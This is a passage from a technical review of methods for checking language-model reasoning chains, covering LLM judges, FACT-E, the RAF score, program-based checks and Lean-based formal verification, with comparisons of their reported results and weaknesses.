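| Model | UroReason: direct judge | UroReason: graph | Hard2Verify: direct judge | Hard2Verify: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 58% | 75% | 66% |
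| GPT-OSS-20B | 54% | 57% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 61% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 55% | 64% | 64% |

By this measure, the graph mostly made lenient graders stricter without making them much better at telling sound segments from problematic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a direct judge, reached 65% on UroReason, more than any version of the graph. On Hard2Verify, by the researchers' own measure, the graph scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the best direct judge, DeepSeek V4-Flash, scored 0.72.

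The finding that the direct judges are lenient is more convincing than the finding that the graph outperforms them, although the prompt may have contributed to the leniency. The judges had to flag steps that were clinically inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted by the case or illogical, but the prompt didn't mention vague or partly true claims, which make up nearly half of the problematic segments.

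One case shows why the graph raises so many false alarms. The patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and had recovered from testicular pain. The model wrote that an emergency was unlikely because there was no fever or sudden severe pain. The physicians agreed, but the graph labelled the statement an orphan because it found no support in the chain. The graph correctly flagged the model's advice that no further imaging was needed, but the physicians wanted a yearly ultrasound.

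The labels could still help a developer see how the reasoning fails. In the clinical chains, 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and 6% to 10% were unsupported, while in mathematics the two were about equally common. The clinical model evidently made many claims without tying them to the case.

### FACT-E: does the chain beat a damaged copy?

Sun and colleagues designed FACT-E, released in April 2026, to cancel out a judge's preference for fluent text or for its own writing. It splits a reasoning chain in two, keeps the first part, and has an LLM rewrite the second with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. The LLM then compares the original second part with the altered one and picks the better continuation. Since both are fluent and come from a language model, a general preference for such text shouldn't favour either.

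FACT-E repeats this at several points in the chain and calculates

faithfulness = share of comparisons in which the original continuation wins

It also asks the LLM, usually three times, whether the chain leads to the correct answer. The chain's consistency is the average probability of the "yes" verdicts, with each "no" counted as zero. The final score is faithfulness × consistency, so a chain needs both to score well.

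The comparison is a sensible way to reduce bias, but a chain can beat a damaged copy of itself and still be wrong. FACT-E would probably give Llama's chain about Henry a high score. The first cut comes after step 1, so both versions always contain that step's false figure of 35 miles, and no comparison tests it. The chain also ends at 25, so it should pass the consistency check.

Sun and colleagues tested FACT-E mainly by having it choose among several chains for the same question. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, the full version chose a correct answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, it scored 91.8%, slightly below the 92.4% from ordinary prompting. It came first or second in eight of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

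These results measure only final answers, so they don't show how well FACT-E finds bad steps. Even the accuracy gains are uncertain. The published prompt for the consistency check has a field for the "ground truth" answer. If the researchers filled it from the answer key, FACT-E could recognise chains with the right answer, which a majority vote can't do. The published comparison prompt always puts the original continuation first, so a judge that favours the first option would raise every chain's score.

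In FACT-E, a language model writes the damaged copies, compares them with the original and judges the consistency. Only the cutting and averaging follow fixed rules, so FACT-E is still an LLM judge, though it answers a more controlled question.

### The RAF score: several weak signals together

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, July 2026) combines four signals into the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, or RAF score.

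| Signal | How the method measures it | What it leaves to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Step validity | Estimates the probability that each step is correct, with extra weight on the weakest step | Judging steps that a program can't check |
| Support for the answer | Asks whether the chain implies the answer, then alters key steps to see whether the answer changes as expected | Judging the implication, making the edits and answering from the edited chain |
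| Agreement on the answer | Generates 16 more solutions and measures how often their answers match | Writing the solutions |
| Stability of the reasoning | Compares the solutions that reach the most common answer | Judging whether their claims match |

Each signal lies between 0 and 1. The score is 100 times their weighted geometric mean, so one very low signal pulls the score down. With equal weights and signals of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70.

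Altering a step tests whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the step is true. If an editor changes 35 to 40 in Henry's chain, the answer should fall from 25 to 20. A model that follows the edit passes the test, even though the original chain mislabelled the 35 miles. Repeated solutions would probably also agree on 25, so only the first signal, which depends on a judge, is likely to expose the error.

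There is no evidence yet that the score works. Shukla and colleagues describe a study with 2,400 human-labelled solutions, but every entry in their results table is still marked "planned". They estimate that the full method would use 12 to 25 times as many tokens as writing one solution. The method also gives no verdict unless at least two altered steps pass its quality checks. If each altered step has a 55% chance of passing, independently of the others, the method would give no verdict 42.5% of the time with three attempts and 13.1% with five.

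One part of the design is useful on its own. When a program can check a calculation, its result overrides the judge's.

### Where a program can decide

Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever a task allows them, and regard a judge with written criteria as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. Their examples include recomputing arithmetic, checking whether a solution satisfies a puzzle's constraints, and replaying the recorded actions of a model that uses software tools.

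A calculator would catch the mistake in an example from Shukla and colleagues, where someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The chain calculates 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct profit of $15. But a calculator would not catch the mistake in Llama's chain about Henry, where the arithmetic is right and only the wording is wrong.

A program can check a plan by simulating it. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking task that Hao and colleagues checked with a program, the simulator can record where every block is. It checks that the rules allow each move before updating the record. If block A sits on block B and the plan starts by picking up B, the program rejects that move. After the last move, it compares the arrangement with the goal.

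A program's verdicts are exact as long as it has the right rules and the chain gives its sums or moves in a fixed format. If the chain is ordinary prose, a language model may have to extract the sums or moves first, and it can make mistakes. A clinical recommendation has no complete set of rules to simulate, so this approach wouldn't have helped with UroReason.

### Checking a step in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. It can express far more than a calculator can, for example that an integer is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Lean to check reasoning chains step by step. GPT-4o translates each step into a formal statement that should be true if the step is correct. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean checks each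 attempt.

Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the second model. A failed proof search is harder to interpret. The prover proved 81.2% of 30,809 statements translated from model-written steps. The rest could be wrong steps, bad translations or true statements that it couldn't prove in 16 attempts. Showing that a step is false would take a proof of its negation.

Safe therefore doesn't reject a step just because its proof fails. It gives the step one of four labels:

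- the step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something;
- the translation failed;
- Lean accepted a proof;
- the translation worked but the prover found no proof.

A small neural network, trained on chains whose answers are known to be right or wrong, turns the sequence of labels into a score for the chain. Safe then combines this score with one from a process reward model.

When Safe chose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a right answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the reward model Math-Shepherd alone and 55.1% for the Lean-based score alone. Combining Math-Shepherd with another ordinary reward model gave 59.6%, so using Lean instead added only 0.4 percentage points. The gain was larger with solutions from DeepSeek-Math, where Safe scored 52.4% and the best such combination scored 50.1%. As with FACT-E, this test measures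 final answers and doesn't show how many bad steps the method catches.

Checking a step takes about four to eight times as many model requests as scoring it with a process reward model. Liu and colleagues also note that some geometry and combinatorics is hard to express in Lean.

### Does the formal statement match the words?

Lean can prove only what the translation says. Henry's first step could become either of these statements:

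| Formal statement | Is it true? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| `20 + 15 = 35` | Yes | Only the sum |
| `(60 - 15) - 20 = 35` | No, the left side is 25 | The claim that the stops are 35 miles apart |

Only the second statement exposes the error. The first looks like a natural translation because it copies the sum in the step, but a model that chose it would give the false step a valid proof.

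A translator can also correct a mistake without flagging it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) planted small changes in written proofs and had seven systems translate them into Lean. For example, if a proof goes from 2*x* + 3 = 17 to 2*x* = 14, the altered version might have 2*x* = 16 instead. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so that Lean can reject it, but most of the translations restored the original.

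| System | Altered numbers restored | Deleted justifications filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 78.6% |
| ProofBridge | 60.6% | 86.4% |
| ProofFlow | 67.4% | 71.4% |

These figures are for proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems, and leave out translations that matched neither version. Only ProofBridge and ProofFlow were built specifically to translate proofs. If a grader relied on such a translation, Lean could approve a corrected proof while the original still contained the error.

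The instructions may have contributed to the problem by asking for Lean code that compiles, which encouraged the systems to repair errors. Safe may also be less prone to this, because it translates each step as a separate statement to prove. ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the altered numbers in theorem statements, compared with 39.4% in proofs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 22.8% in statements, so translating one claim at a time doesn't guarantee that errors survive.

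Researchers often use an LLM judge again to catch bad translations. In *HERMES* (2025), a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and an LLM decides whether the result means the same as the original step. The judge in *Magenta* (2026) compares the Lean statement with the question and a proposed answer. It is instructed not to solve the problem and to accept a faithful translation of a wrong answer. This rule is sensible because the judge might otherwise prefer a translation that hides the mistake.

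*LeanPRM* (2026) requires a separate explanation for every line of a Lean proof, so each comparison is short. In *MathAdv* (2026), a second LLM and a human expert both compare each formal problem with the original. An expert can't do this for millions of steps, but could check a sample. Someone who reads `20 + 15 = 35` next to Henry's first step should notice that the formal version leaves out the stops.
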